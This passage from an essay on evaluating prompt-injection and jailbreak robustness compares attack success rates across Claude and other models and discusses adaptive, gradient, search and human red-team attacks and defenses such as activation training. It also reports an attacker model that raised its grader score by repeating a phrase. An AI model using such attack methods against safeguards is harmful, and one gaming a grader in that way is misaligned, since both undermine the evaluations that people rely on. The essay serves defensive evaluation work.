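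Published figures for Anthropic's models show how attack success grows in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports figures from the Opus 4.6 system card, including a test in which the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for two newer models.

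| Model | One attempt | More attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in 10% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, and the attacker can't succeed in more than 10% of scenarios, even with unlimited attempts. If every scenario had the same 5% rate, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed. An evaluator who makes only one attempt per scenario can't distinguish these cases. The formula can also underestimate the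 success rate, because an attacker who learns from failures gets better with each attempt.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported attack success rates by number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for a set of known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

Even a long run of failed attacks leaves some doubt. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, there would still be a 55% chance of seeing no success in 6,000. The assistant's prompt also explicitly prohibited revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails, and reasoning has helped most with clear instructions like these. Willison finds that attacks have become much harder, but still advises against using such a system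 where an injection could do irreversible damage.

### Where text differs from images

Attacks on image classifiers are limited to a perturbation budget, which keeps the correct label the same. Text has no agreed equivalent. Zaremba and colleagues instead measured the attacker's effort, as the number of invented examples, attempts, soft tokens or optimization steps. These measures can't be converted into one another, so robustness can't be plotted against a single budget.

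An attack on an image classifier with no limit on its changes has to succeed, so a failure is a warning sign that the attack is flawed. Evaluators lose this warning sign in the o1 arithmetic tasks, where the correct answer stays the same whatever the attacker writes in the marked block. The attacker can't change the instruction to ignore that block, so a perfect model could withstand any amount of text, and an unlimited attack may fail because the model is robust. The defender loses this advantage when the attacker writes the whole request.

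Developers can use the same separation outside the model. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that choose an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the design of these defenses would have stopped the attack in most of the paper's scenarios. These defenses work only for some tasks, though, and make the agent noticeably less useful.

Gradient attacks on text are much weaker than PGD on images, because a token can't change by a small amount. One standard method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and used one on only one defense, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. The weakness of gradient attacks helps defenders in practice but makes defenses harder to evaluate. When a black-box attack beats PGD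 on an image classifier, it suggests that the defense masks gradients, but black-box attacks on text often beat gradient attacks even on undefended models, so the same result is weak evidence about a language model's defense.

People also find attacks that programs miss. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants as a group succeeded in all, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because up to about 500 of them worked on each scenario and the search attack ran only once on each. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. On images, simple programs have long been better than people at finding adversarial examples. A low success rate for automated attacks is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

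Better reasoning may also help the attacker, whereas progress in language models doesn't improve PGD. The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its largest thinking budget to write new candidates, though Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how much the thinking contributed.

An image classifier that labels a cat as guacamole is plainly wrong, but the correct behavior for a language model can be ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues blamed this ambiguity for their poor results on harmful requests. The programs that grade answers can also introduce errors. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exposed no weakness in the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked successful attacks by hand. Ambiguity can make a model look more or less robust than it is.

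The clearest advantage of longer reasoning over image purification as a defense is that it usually improves a model's ordinary performance, while purification usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Companies therefore already have a reason to use longer reasoning, and even a small gain in robustness is worth having. They can also raise the reasoning effort only for high-stakes requests.

But this benefit complicates the evaluation, because a model that gets better at everything will also fail fewer security tests. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "safetywashing" (presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety). They argue that general ability alone doesn't explain their results, because models with more pretraining did worse on similar tests in earlier work. An evaluator can check this directly by measuring performance with and without the attack at each effort level.

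### Adaptive attacks on reasoning models in 2026

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained a separate attacker model against each of five open reasoning models. When the models had no added defense, the attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time at both prompt injection and jailbreaks, so reasoning alone didn't protect these models from an attacker trained against them. But the models are small, and the experiments don't compare different lengths of reasoning.

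Shah and colleagues also compared two training methods that teach a model to respond to an attacked prompt as it would to the clean one. One trains the model's whole output, including its reasoning, while the other trains only its internal activations at a few tokens just before the reasoning starts. The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, show that fixed attacks can be very misleading.

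| Training method | Success of fixed injections (one benchmark) | Success of trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| Activations before the reasoning | 29.6% | 37.0% |

An evaluator with only the fixed attacks would have chosen the method that did worse against a trained attacker.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests a useful sixth test. They replaced a model's reasoning with a chain in which the undefended model had decided to comply with a harmful request. The model with activation training still refused, while in their example the model trained on whole outputs complied. This test can show whether a model's safety depends on its reasoning going well.

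Other evidence from 2026 is mixed, and less of it comes from attackers who adapted to each model. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several messages. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, though the two groups may differ in more than reasoning, and misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment* (2026) found the opposite trend from the o1 study: refusals weakened steadily as the reasoning got longer. It applied the same attacks at every length, so it resembles a transfer test and doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to each length.

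Human attackers still find weaknesses in the strongest models. In a competition run by Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. Every model failed at least some of the time (Dziemian, 2026).

Claude Opus 5 has the best results for a defender. On the benchmark that Schneier discusses, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to replay a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 might do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. That result apparently includes the filters in Anthropic's products, since 3.70% of attempts succeeded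 without them. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, up to about 2% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable to the same attacks. Reasoning also seems to contribute little to Opus 5's robustness, because switching off extended thinking hardly changed its results without the filters.
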